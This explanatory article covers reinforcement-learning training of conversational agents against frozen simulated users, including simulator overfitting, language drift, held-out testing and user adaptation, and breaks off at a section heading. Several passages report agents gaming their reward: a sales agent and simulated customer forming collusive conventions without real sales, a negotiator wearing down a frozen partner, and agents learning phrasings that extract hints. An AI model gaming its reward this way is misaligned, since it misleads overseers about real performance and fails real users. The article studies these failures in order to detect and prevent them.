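# Training an agent against a frozen simulated user: what it costs, and when to refresh or update the simulator

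## How an agent is trained against a simulated user, and why the user is usually frozen

Many AI agents work by talking with people, for example to take bookings, handle complaints, sell cars or tutor students. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries something, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This takes a very large number of conversations, so developers replace the human user with a program called a user simulator, today usually a language model instructed to act as a customer, patient or student.

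In most of this work, only the agent learns. The simulator is frozen, meaning that its weights, prompt and sampling settings stay the same throughout the agent's training. The alternative is joint training, in which developers update the agent and the simulator in the same run, each on its conversations with the other. Joint training has had problems, beginning with the mechanics of training, although it seems more realistic because real users change in response to the systems they use.

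### One training step

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) trained restaurant-booking agents against simulators with goals such as finding a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east of the city and booking a table for five at 12:15 on Monday. Only the simulator is given the goal. It opens with a request, the agent asks a question or looks something up, the simulator answers, and the two alternate until the task is complete or the turns run out. A scoring rule then compares the outcome with the goal. In this paper, success added 1 to the score, failure subtracted 1, and every additional turn subtracted 0.1. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights to make the messages it sent in high-scoring conversations more likely, while the simulator's weights stay fixed.

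The notation in Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, fits nearly all work of this kind, and a lightly simplified version will do here. Write c for the hidden context (the goal and anything else only the simulator knows) and Hₜ for the conversation up to the user's latest message. The agent is a policy π with weights θ, meaning a probability distribution over possible replies. The simulator is a distribution u with weights φ. Each exchange then consists of two draws:

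yₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ ; θ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ u( · | c, Hₜ, yₜ ; φ)

The agent's reply yₜ depends only on the conversation so far. The user's next message xₜ₊₁ depends on the hidden context as well. Repeating the two draws until the conversation ends produces a trajectory τ, which also includes any tool calls and their results, and a reward function R(c, τ) scores it. Training searches for the θ that makes the expected reward as large as possible:

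J(θ ; φ) = E[ R(c, τ) ]

The average is over tasks and the conversations that this agent and this simulator produce. The simulator's weights φ appear in the formula because they affect the average, but training doesn't change them.

In the textbook picture of reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, and the environment's transition rule determines the next state. Here the state is the conversation so far and the action is the agent's message. The next state is the same conversation with two more messages on the end. Appending messages is mechanical, so apart from tool results all the uncertainty about what happens next sits in u. The simulator therefore *is* the transition rule. Leaving aside the opening message and the tools, the probability of a whole conversation is a product over turns:

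P(τ | c) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | Hₜ ; θ) · u(xₜ₊₁ | c, Hₜ, yₜ ; φ)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to θ removes every term in u, because none of them contains θ. The update needs only the agent's probabilities, so the simulator can be a hand-written program or a commercial model whose weights the developer has never seen. The simulator still determines which conversations occur, and therefore which of the agent's habits are rewarded.

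Most recent systems update the agent with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each task, the agent holds several conversations with the simulator, say eight, all starting from the same hidden goal. GRPO computes each conversation's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the conversation's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If three of the eight succeed with reward 1 and five fail with reward 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The algorithm then makes every token the agent wrote in the successes more likely and every token it wrote in the failures less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from changing any single token's probability. If all eight conversations score the same, the agent learns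 nothing from that task at that step. The transcript also contains the simulator's words, but a mask keeps them out of the update, as *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains. Many versions also penalise the agent for moving away from its starting model. *IB-RL* gives that penalty a small weight, while *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops it to encourage exploration.

*UserRL* is a set of eight conversational training environments, five of which its developers used for training. One run goes through about 2,000 tasks 15 times, with 8 conversations per task each time and up to 16 turns per conversation. That makes at most 3.84 million requests to the simulator, which Qian and colleagues round to 4 million. The total assumes that every conversation reaches the turn limit and that every environment calls a language model, although one of the five answers by rule. People could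 not replace the simulator at this scale. At half a minute per reply, 3.84 million replies would take 32,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for sixteen people, and they would have to start again if the reward changed. The actual run took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. To test their agents on real users, the developers recruited five PhD students, who covered the test tasks of two environments. The developers judged a closed commercial model too expensive at this volume for their main reinforcement learning runs, so the open-weight Qwen3-32B played the user there and the stronger GPT-4o played it in the final tests. GPT-4o also played the user in the example conversations that the agents imitated before reinforcement learning, and in a few extra training runs for comparison, which generally produced somewhat better agents.

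### Three kinds of simulator

The oldest kind of simulator in use follows an agenda. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) describes one for booking cinema tickets. Before each conversation, the program draws a goal from a file that the researchers compiled from human dialogues. The goal consists of constraints the user can state, such as the film, the date and the number of people, and questions the user wants answered. The program keeps pending items on a stack, adding new ones and removing finished ones as the conversation proceeds, and the stack determines what the user does next. When the agent announces that it is ready to book, the program checks that the stack is empty and that the tickets match the constraints. A simulator like this is consistent, and the agent can't change its goal through clever phrasing. But developers have to write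 rules for every new domain. Shi and colleagues found many corner cases even in restaurant search, and they thought rules impractical for a task like negotiation.

A prompted language model needs no such rules and no training data. According to Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, the prompt typically specifies the user's goal (such as exchanging shoes for a larger size) and behavior (such as being concise). But these models learned to be helpful assistants, so a model playing a patient volunteers every symptom in its prompt, while real patients forget or withhold some.

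The remaining kind of simulated user is a model fine-tuned on human turns. Developers train it on logs of real conversations to predict the person's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Wang and colleagues started their simulated car buyers from about 50,000 transcripts of Chinese sales calls. *UserLM-R1* (2026) describes a trained simulator that reasons about the user's goal before speaking. Its developers used it as a practice partner for sales and recruitment agents. MIMESIS, published in October 2026, illustrates current practice, which is to fit the simulator to human data, freeze it, and then train the agent.

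Learned simulators have not always been an improvement. In a 2019 comparison by Shi and colleagues, human judges gave an overall score of 2.64 to a simulator learned end to end and 4.50 to one that used an agenda and template sentences. The best score, 4.74, went to a hybrid in which a learned model chose what to do and templates supplied the words. Li and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent can learn the errors and loopholes of a learned simulator, which makes the agent look better than it is.

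### What freezing fixes, and what still varies

A frozen simulator is a fixed function from a conversation to a distribution over next messages, but the conversations it produces still vary. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), on training sales agents, models the simulator as a policy that depends on the dialogue so far and on a persona, such as a price-sensitive or sceptical customer, which stays the same until the conversation ends. Goals and personas change between conversations, while the prompt template stays the same. Random sampling also varies the wording, where the settings allow it. Most importantly, the simulator's replies depend on what the agent has just said.

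A frozen simulator's stance can change during a conversation, but the change doesn't carry over to the next one. In one of the *UserRL* environments, the simulated user begins each conversation in strong agreement with a controversial claim and can move through seven levels to strong disagreement if the agent argues well enough. An agent may discover a trick that works and use it ten thousand times, and the simulator will be as susceptible to it the last time as the first, whereas real customers would have learned to recognize it.

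When the simulator is a model rented from a commercial provider, the provider may replace the model behind a given name, which changes the simulator even if the developer changes nothing. Requesting a specific dated version reduces that risk.

### Why developers freeze the simulator

The classic reason for freezing the simulated user is that updating both the agent and its partner "led to divergence from human language", as *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reported in one sentence, without figures. Its agents had to divide books, hats and balls with a partner, and each side had private values for the items. The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved one copy by reinforcement learning against a second, fixed copy. As a further precaution, they followed every four reinforcement learning updates with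 one update on the human data. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still describe training against a fixed counterpart as the standard approach.

What Lewis and colleagues ran into now goes by the name of language drift, the movement of a trained pair's messages away from the form or meaning they have for people. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, offered a plain diagnosis. The models learn their language from human text, and then the reward changes to task success alone. From that point they have no incentive to keep the language they started with. Drawing on earlier experiments, Lu and colleagues distinguish drift in structure ("is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?"), in meaning ("an old teaching" comes to stand for an old man) and in function, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another. Their own test bed included a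 game in which one model translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. A pair can settle on bad English that the second model still turns into the right German. (Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, repeatedly trains a model to imitate a copy that has had a short spell of practice on the task.)

In an invented example, a hotel-booking agent and a simulated guest develop a private convention as they train together. Both are rewarded when the room fits the guest's budget, minus a small penalty for each turn. The budget is low, middling or high, and only the simulator is given it. Before training, the agent asks what the guest would like to spend, the simulator says it hopes to stay under £80, and the agent books a cheap room. During training, random sampling produces a conversation in which the agent asks only "Hotel?", the simulator, which happens to have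 a low budget, replies "Lovely", and the agent books a cheap room without any evidence of the budget. The room fits and the conversation is shorter than the others in its group, so it gets the highest score. The update then makes the simulator slightly more likely to say "Lovely" when its budget is low, and the agent slightly more likely to respond by booking a cheap room. The exchange now happens more often and is rewarded each time, until "Lovely" means under £80. The pair score higher than they did in plain English, but a real guest who says "Lovely" out of politeness gets a cheap room whatever their budget.

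With a frozen simulator, the convention never forms. Guests with plenty of money keep saying "Lovely" as often as guests with little, so if the three budgets are equally common, a cheap room is the right response one time in three. Over many conversations, guessing from "Lovely" scores worse than asking. If two words swap meanings both in what one side writes and in how the other side reads, the task reward doesn't change, so nothing in joint training keeps words tied to their human meanings. If one side is frozen, only the other can swap, and doing so lowers its reward.

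Current language models start with far better English than the networks of 2017, but training an agent and its simulated user together can still go wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a sales agent and a simulated customer on a shared reward, and the two developed what the researchers call "collusive conventions", patterns that raised the shared score without producing real sales. When tested with a different simulated customer, the agent got at least one agreement in three attempts with 38.0% of customer profiles, compared with 89.6% after similar training with separate rewards.

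Some of an agent's language can still drift when the simulated user is frozen. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study a single model that has no partner and writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. They define drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model's output, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. They prove that if the reward depends only on the final answer, training sets no upper limit on how far the reasoning text can drift, whereas supervised training on a fixed dataset does. The theorem doesn't predict how far a given run will drift. In their experiments, drift arose on tasks that the base model could not already do.

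A frozen simulator can therefore keep a conversational agent's language from drifting only in the messages the simulator reads. The agent's private reasoning before each reply can still drift. Even in the messages, the simulator limits drift only to the extent that it responds differently to drifted language. A language model will probably answer "is cat?" as readily as the full question, in which case the reward does not favour the grammatical version.

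Joint training would be difficult even if both sides kept to perfect English, because each has to learn while the other is changing. To the agent, a simulator that learns is an environment whose transition rule keeps changing. A tactic that worked at step 100 may fail at step 200 because the simulator has learned to resist it, or keep working only because the simulator has learned to give in. Wang and colleagues, who favour training both sides, attribute the instability to this, and their own run without safeguards collapsed. Shi and colleagues raised the same concern in 2019 and also objected that joint training requires designing a reward for the simulator.

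Updating the simulator during training also makes the agent's reward harder to interpret. With a frozen simulator, a rising reward curve means that the agent has got better at dealing with that simulator. When both sides learn, the curve could also rise because the user became easier, or fall because the user became tougher. Freezing the simulator also helps experimenters vary one thing at a time. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trains agents to cope with users who leave things out, first tried changing the simulator's size. That changed several properties of the conversation at once, so the paper kept one simulator and varied only how much of the user's information reached the agent.

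Freezing is therefore a sensible default, but it can lead to simulator overfitting, where gains against the training simulator do not carry over to other simulators or to people. This was already visible in 2017, when Lewis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a negotiator against a frozen partner. It averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against that partner, up from 5.4 for the version that only imitated people. Against people, it averaged 4.3, below the imitator's 4.7. When it reached a deal, the terms were slightly better for it, but it reached one less often (67.3% of the time, against 76.5% for the imitator). The researchers noticed that their reward-seeking agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The frozen partner tended to give way, while people often walked away with nothing rather than agree.

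A developer who wants to reduce that drawback has three options. The first is to keep the simulator *frozen* but use it better, for example by widening the range of users it simulates. The second is a *refresh*, which replaces the frozen simulator between training rounds with one refitted to newer human data. The third is a *partial update*, which lets the simulator change while the agent trains, but under limits such as a lower learning rate, a separate reward, or updates to only a few settings.

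## Measuring how far the agent has overfitted one simulator

The simplest measure of simulator overfitting is the agent's average reward with the training simulator minus its average reward with the people it will serve. For the negotiator that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017, that is 7.1 − 4.3 = 2.8 points out of 10. But before any reinforcement learning, the version that only imitated people already scored 0.7 points higher with the simulator than with people. A useful measurement has to separate this initial gap from the gap that reinforcement learning added.

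### The gap as a covariance

In an appendix to the IB-RL paper, Wang and colleagues derive an exact expression for the gap, which they call the static-counterpart mismatch. Hold the agent fixed, and write u for the training simulator and u′ for a user the agent meets after deployment, drawn from some population of users. Then:

J_train = E[ R(c, τ) ], averaged over conversations with u

J_deploy = E[ R(c, τ) ], averaged over conversations with users u′ from that population

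gap = J_train − J_deploy

The probability of a conversation is again a product of the agent's terms and the user's terms. Divide its probability with u′ by its probability with u. The agent is the same in both cases, so its terms cancel. If the tasks and tools are also the same, what remains is a likelihood ratio that depends only on the user's replies:

∏ₜ u′(xₜ₊₁ | c, Hₜ, yₜ) / u(xₜ₊₁ | c, Hₜ, yₜ)

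Let w(τ) be the average of this ratio over the deployment users. A conversation τ with w(τ) = 2 is twice as common after deployment as in training.

The derivation takes three steps. First, weighting every training conversation by w turns an average over training conversations into an average over deployment conversations, so J_deploy = E[R · w], with the average taken over conversations with u. Second, the average of w itself is 1, because the weights turn one probability distribution into another and both sum to 1. Third, the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so E[R · w] = J_train + Cov(R, w). Rearranging gives:

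J_train − J_deploy = −Cov(R, w) = Cov(R, 1 − w)

The gap is therefore positive when the conversations that earn high reward tend to be ones that deployment users seldom produce.

The first step assumes that the simulator can produce every conversation that deployment users can (the support assumption). If real customers sometimes hang up halfway through and the simulator never does, no reweighting of simulated conversations will represent those calls. Wang and colleagues state the reverse condition, that deployment users could say anything the simulator can, but the derivation needs the simulator to cover the users. A language model sampled at a temperature above zero meets the support assumption in principle, since it gives every possible message some probability. Common settings such as top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, break it. The formula then leaves out conversations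 the agent has never practiced.

Suppose a sales agent gets a reward of 1 if the customer says yes and 0 otherwise. The simulator says yes 80% of the time and real users 50%. The weight of a yes is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and the weight of a no is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Their average in training is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, as it should be. Since 1 − w averages zero, the covariance is the average of R × (1 − w), which is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30. That equals the gap, 0.80 − 0.50.

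Developers can't compute w for real people, because nobody knows how likely a customer was to type a particular sentence. If the deployment user is another language model with known probabilities, w can be computed, but the ratios multiply from turn to turn. Five replies with the ratios in the example give weights between 0.1 and 98, so a few conversations would dominate the estimate. Developers therefore have to measure the gap directly, by running the agent with other partners. The formula still helps them find the cause, because they can read the highest-scoring training conversations and ask whether a person would have replied as the simulator did.

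### Why the raw gap misleads

A positive covariance can mean that the agent has learned to exploit the simulator, or that the simulator was already more likely than real users to say yes before training. Suppose that before training, the simulator in the example said yes 60% of the time and real users 30%. The gap was then 0.30, the same as it is now. Training raised the success rate by 20 points with both, so the agent has not overfitted.

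An agent can succeed much more often with simulated users than with real people, even when it hasn't been trained against those simulators. Phan and colleagues kept the agent, GPT-5.5, fixed and changed only who played the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% with three frontier models as customers, a gap of about 20 points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks, points to some of the reasons. Simulated users volunteer more information at the start and push back less when a conversation goes wrong.

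The gap can also understate overfitting. When Phan and colleagues used pretrained models with no instruction training as customers, the agent's success rate was 15 to 16 points lower than with people. An agent trained against such a customer could overfit badly and still show no gap.

You can control for the partner's difficulty by comparing different agents with the same test partner, or by running the untrained agent with every partner and comparing the gains from training. The gain with the training simulator minus the gain with the test partner equals the change in the gap between the two scores since training began. For the 2017 negotiator, the gain was +1.7 with the frozen partner and −0.4 with people, so training widened the gap by 2.1 points.

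Comparing the trained agent with the untrained one can reverse a conclusion about overfitting. *Not Every User Says It All* tested agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with ordinary users and with users whose messages were damaged by replacing each sentence with an "inaudible" marker 40% of the time. An agent trained on undamaged messages succeeded 53.9% of the time with ordinary users and 41.2% with damaged messages, a gap of 12.7 points. The untrained agent had scored 46.7% and 32.0%, so training raised success by 7.2 points with ordinary users and by 9.2 with damaged messages. A second agent, trained on damaged messages, reached only 39.2% with them. Nearly all of the 12.7-point gap therefore came from the difficulty of working with missing information.

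### An experiment that varied only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained agents for general conversation with different simulators, keeping the training algorithm, scoring rubric and judges the same. Every agent in the main comparison started from the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The judges were two language models that could see the user's goal, which was hidden from the agent. They scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10 for how well it served that goal, and the average of their scores was the reward. A training run took about 300 steps and 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges.

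All four training simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The basic role-play simulator followed a prompt to act as a user with a stated goal. A second version opened with a real user's first message and role-played from there. A third added a persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth was the human-fitted simulator. To build it, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models. They built a second human-fitted simulator from later, non-overlapping WildChat conversations and used it only for testing.

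The table gives the untrained agent's score out of 100 with each test partner, and how many points each trained agent gained over that score.

| Test partner | Untrained agent's score | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with role-play, real opening | Trained with role-play, real opening and personas | Trained with human-fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | +20.0 | +19.1 | +19.1 | +20.2 |
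| Role-play, real opening | 63.3 | +19.6 | +23.5 | +23.0 | +24.2 |
| Role-play, real opening and personas | 63.1 | +16.7 | +18.9 | +20.7 | +21.7 |
| Human-fitted | 60.9 | +12.0 | +17.3 | +19.4 | +21.6 |
| Second human-fitted (test only) | 61.1 | +11.9 | +13.6 | +15.7 | +21.7 |

The agent trained with basic role-play gained 20.0 points with its training partner and 12.0 with the human-fitted one, so 8.0 points of its improvement did not carry over. After training, its scores with the two partners differed by 15.6 points (88.5 against 72.9), but they had already differed by 7.6 before training. The agent trained with the human-fitted simulator gained 21.6 points with its training partner and 21.7 with the human-fitted simulator it had not trained with. It also had the highest score with every partner.

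Subtracting the untrained score does not remove every difference between partners, because an agent that starts at 68.5 has less room to improve than one that starts at 60.9. Suh and colleagues therefore compare agents only within a row. The spread between agents also varies by row. The four trained agents finished within 1.1 points of one another with the basic role-play partner, but were spread over 9.8 points with the second human-fitted partner. A developer who tested only with basic role-play would have concluded that the choice of training simulator hardly matters.

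The difference between agents also depended on conversation length. Suh and colleagues compared the agent trained with the human-fitted simulator and the one trained with the simulator that role-plays after a real opening. When the role-play simulator was the test partner, the difference stayed about the same at every length. With the human-fitted simulator as the partner, both agents did worse in longer conversations, but the role-play-trained agent's performance fell faster. Longer conversations may contain harder requests, but that alone would not explain why the difference grew with only one partner. A test that stops after one or two exchanges would miss much of the overfitting.

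The scores in the table come from the same two judges that supplied the training reward. An agent that had merely learned to score well with those judges would gain with every partner, including the held-out ones, so even the 12-point gain may overstate its improvement. To check the results without those judges, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the agent writes only the last reply. Three different language models checked each reply against a list of requirements, and the agent that met more of them won. Against the untrained agent, the three role-play-trained agents won 55.4%, 59.9% and 61.3% of the time, in the order of the table, and the agent trained with the human-fitted simulator won 68.4%. The human-fitted simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing. The two did not differ significantly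 in mathematics and coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong.

The researchers then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a short creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with two unnamed agents side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time and continuing from it. The win rates, with ties counted as half and 95% intervals in brackets, were:

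- basic role-play against the untrained agent: 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9)
- human-fitted against the untrained agent: 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8)
- human-fitted against basic role-play: 57.3% (53.4 to 61.1)

So although the agent had gained 20 points with the simulated user it trained with, the human participants found it no better than the model it started from. The interval is also consistent with a small gain or loss. Some participants called the agent's writing thorough, but others found it stiff and full of bullet points.

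Using a newer or larger model for the role-play simulator did not significantly improve the agents trained against it. With personas included, Suh and colleagues replaced the original 14-billion-parameter model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting agents beat the untrained one on WildBench 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the original, and none of those differences was significant. A larger model did help human-fitted simulators, but only at the largest size tested. Agents trained with versions of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user.

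They also trained an agent without a simulator. It wrote single replies to real conversations from the same collection, and the same judges scored them. On WildBench, this agent beat all three role-play-trained agents and matched the one trained on the human-fitted simulator. It had an advantage there because the test has the same form as its training, and the agent trained on the human-fitted simulator did better with every simulated partner. Still, a developer has little reason to use a simulator that can't beat this simpler method.

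The study has several limits. Its agents were small, with 3 billion parameters in the main comparison and 1.5 billion in a repeat that ranked the simulators in the same order on WildBench. Each combination of starting model and simulator was trained only once, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs. The human test covered only writing in English, where success is largely a matter of taste. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks. Across eight environments, agents trained with their human-fitted simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine unseen user models, but those user models were also simulators.

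### When overfitting appears during a run

Suh and colleagues compared finished agents, whereas *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracked its agents throughout training, which showed when the damage began. These agents handle service requests by changing records in a database. Their reward comes from comparing the final database with the correct one, so they can't raise their score by impressing a judge.

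The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the user. The two runs differed only in the simulator's sampling temperature, which controls how random its wording is. At 0.1 the simulator nearly always chooses its most likely next word, and at 1.0 it varies much more. The agent trained against the low-temperature simulator earned more reward, and sooner, so a developer looking only at the reward curve would have preferred that agent.

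Tests with another user model gave the opposite result. With GPT-4.1 playing the customer in τ²-bench's retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at temperature 0.1 rose until about step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. It did not drop with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent. GPT-4.1's difficulty as a customer can't explain the drop, because each curve tracks one agent's scores with the same customer over the course of training.

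The covariance formula suggests that a low temperature does this by concentrating the simulator's probability on a few replies, so the agent collects its reward in conversations that a different user would seldom continue in the same way. Zeng and colleagues describe agents learning phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable answers from the simulator. The step at which the score turned is specific to this pair of models and these tasks, and in other runs the score may turn earlier, later or never.

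The main LOGIGEN results have a related weakness. The agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7% for the base model. Both scores come from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, which was also the simulator used to train the agent. The gain is real with that simulator, but some of it may not carry over to others.

### A testing procedure

**Developers should choose the test partners before training begins.** Wang and colleagues required that held-out partners share no weights, prompts or reward rules with the training system, which is a good standard. At least one held-out simulator should come from a different model family, and at least one should be fitted to human turns, because the role-play partners in Suh and colleagues' table did a poor job of distinguishing between agents. One held-out partner is too few because results can vary widely between partners. A negotiator that Wang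 and colleagues trained against a frozen partner reached a deal with that partner 89.7% of the time, but with two held-out models the rates were 79.4% and 59.6%.

**Every partner, including the training simulator, should get the same new tasks.** If the training simulator gets the old tasks and the others get new ones, the gap in the agent's scores will also include the effect of whatever it has memorized about the old tasks. Scoring should use a rule or a database check where possible, and otherwise judges that played no part in training. Someone should also read a sample of the test conversations. Wang and colleagues had two people judge 200 simulated sales calls, and each agreed with the recorded outcome 92% of the time.

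**Measuring gains requires the agent's score with each partner before reinforcement learning.** If the agent first imitates example conversations, this baseline should be measured after that stage, so that the gains come from training with the simulator.

**The agent should be tested throughout the run, because a single test can mislead.** In an exploratory experiment in *Not Every User Says It All*, agents trained with a smaller and a larger simulator were each better with their own partner after four passes through the data, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. Testing every 50 steps is a reasonable starting point. In a 1,000-step run like Zeng and colleagues', that would give at least six measurements after the peak. Suh and colleagues' runs used 320 conversations per step, or 16,000 in 50 steps, so 400 test conversations with each of three partners would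 add only 7.5%.

With 400 conversations and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise. Comparing checkpoints task by task reduces the noise by removing differences in task difficulty. Differences between separate training runs are harder to judge. *Not Every User Says It All* found a spread of 6.1 points among three runs of the same configuration, so confirming a small advantage for one simulator over another takes repeated runs.

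A workable rule is to save every tested checkpoint and stop training when the average held-out gain has been clearly below its best for two tests in a row, even if the training reward is still rising. The developer then goes back to the best checkpoint. Suh and colleagues chose checkpoints at the point where reward on unseen conversations levelled off. That rule would have missed the fall in Zeng and colleagues' low-temperature run if the training simulator had been the partner. Choosing the best of many checkpoints slightly inflates its score, so one partner should stay out of these tests until the choice is final.

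The last step should be a test with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also found that simulators often rate agents more favourably than people do, and it concludes that claims about real users need separate tests with humans. Such a test can be fairly small. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 participants for each pair of agents, which gave intervals of about 4 points either way, and the 283 participants cost about $2,830, at $10 each. If the outcome is simply success or failure, distinguishing a 50% success rate from 60% takes nearly 400 conversations per agent, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The test should include the untrained agent. Comparing only the two trained agents would have shown Suh and colleagues which one people preferred, but not that 100,000 conversations with the basic role-play simulator had produced no improvement that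 people could detect.

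## Users who learn from the agent, and what a frozen simulator misses

A test where each person uses the agent once shows how people treat an unfamiliar agent. Returning users learn what the agent does well, what it will ask and how to get around it. User adaptation is a change in how people behave because of their experience with the agent. It can happen within a conversation, across one person's sessions, or across a population over months. A frozen simulator can reproduce some of the adaptation within a conversation, but normally none of the adaptation across sessions or a population.

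### Three time scales

People adjust within minutes during a conversation. Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, found that 500 regular users of the image generator Midjourney lengthened their prompts step by step while working on one picture, and changed the most influential words first. Using a statistical model of this process, Lin estimates that users who couldn't react to earlier images would need 313% more prompts to get the same result. A simulated customer can adjust too, for example by objecting when the agent asks the same question a third time. But it may object less often than a person would, since *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated users push back less.

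A frozen simulator keeps nothing between sessions unless the developer gives it a memory. A real customer who learns that the agent can't do anything without an order number will have it ready next time. The simulated customer arrives without it every time, so the agent gets no practice with customers who have learned how it works. A simulator fitted to real logs will include some returning customers, but their habits will reflect what they learned from whatever agent produced those logs.

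Over months, a whole user population can change, partly because users share what they learn. Midjourney's users keep public lists of the styles and artists each version recognizes, so a newcomer can start with what others have learned. A simulator's population is fixed at the date of its data, and if that date is before the agent's release, nobody in the data had used the agent.

A change this large may come from a product attracting different customers rather than from users adapting. Older data also isn't always harmful. Suh and colleagues' best agent gained as much with a simulator built from older conversations as with one built from later conversations, although none of the people in either set of conversations had used that agent.

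### Two errors

Let mₖ stand for what a user remembers about the agent at the start of session k. The user's replies now depend on that memory, and the session's conversation τₖ changes it by some rule g:

xₜ₊₁ ~ u( · | c, mₖ, Hₜ, yₜ ; φ)

mₖ₊₁ = g(mₖ, τₖ)

Over K sessions with the same user, the agent's expected total reward is:

E[ R(c₁, τ₁) + R(c₂, τ₂) + … + R(c_K, τ_K) ]

In ordinary training, the simulated user starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and the reward covers only that conversation. The reward therefore doesn't reflect how a message would affect later conversations if the user remembered it.

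The agent therefore never learns to benefit from users who will learn. In an invented example, an airline's agent can end a conversation by suggesting that next time the customer put the booking code and the new date in the first message. The tip adds one turn, which lowers the score by 0.1 under Shi and colleagues' scoring rule. Half of customers remember it and save two turns, worth 0.2, in every later conversation. For a customer who comes back four times, the tip is worth 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.3 on average. In training it is worth −0.1 every time, so the agent learns not to give it.

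Training also never penalizes habits that users will come to resent, ignore or exploit. Suppose a shop's agent gives a £20 discount to anyone who threatens to cancel. If 5% of simulated customers threaten, the discount costs an average of £1 per conversation, which may be less than the sales it saves. That share stays at 5% throughout training, but if real customers find out about the discount and 40% start threatening, the average cost rises to £8.

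Giving the simulator a memory would correct either error only if the reward also ran across sessions. If the reward still stops at the end of each conversation, the tip still scores −0.1, and paying off the customer who is threatening now still looks worthwhile.

### The user as a second learner

Dialogue researchers made this argument long before language models could play users. Pietquin (2012), in *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, pointed out that people adapt to a system's performance and strategy, and called this "co-adaptation". Statistical simulators of the time consisted largely of conditional probabilities, such as how likely each reply is after a given question. Pietquin proposed modelling the user instead as someone trying to reach a goal efficiently with the system's help. This simulated user adapts when the system changes, because the efficient way to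 use the system changes too. Pietquin pointed to inverse reinforcement learning as a way to infer what users are trying to achieve, by finding a reward that would explain their recorded behavior. Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, outlined a framework in which the system and the simulated user each keep optimizing their behavior as the other changes.

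In *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game* (2015), Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues objected that if two learners each treat the other as part of a stable environment, their strategies may never settle. They described dialogue as a stochastic game, in which each side has its own reward and the next state depends on both sides' actions. The goal of training is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

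In their test, two programs each held a secret number from 1 to 5 and tried to guess the other's, over a channel that garbled up to 40% of messages. A correct guess earned 1 point, and asking for confirmation lost 0.2. An algorithm designed for such games sensibly asked for confirmation more often as the channel got worse. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, had not learned to ask for confirmation after 500,000 practice dialogues. A variant that adjusts its learning speed did ask, but about equally often at every noise level.

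No people took part, and one program's gain was always the other's loss, which limits how far the result applies to customer service. In a purely competitive game, a program prepared for the best possible opponent can only benefit when the real one plays worse, but in a shared task the partner's mistakes hurt both sides. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The program plans for a payoff of 3 in the competitive game and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake, whereas in the cooperative game it plans for 8 and gets 1.

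### A frozen human model tested with real people

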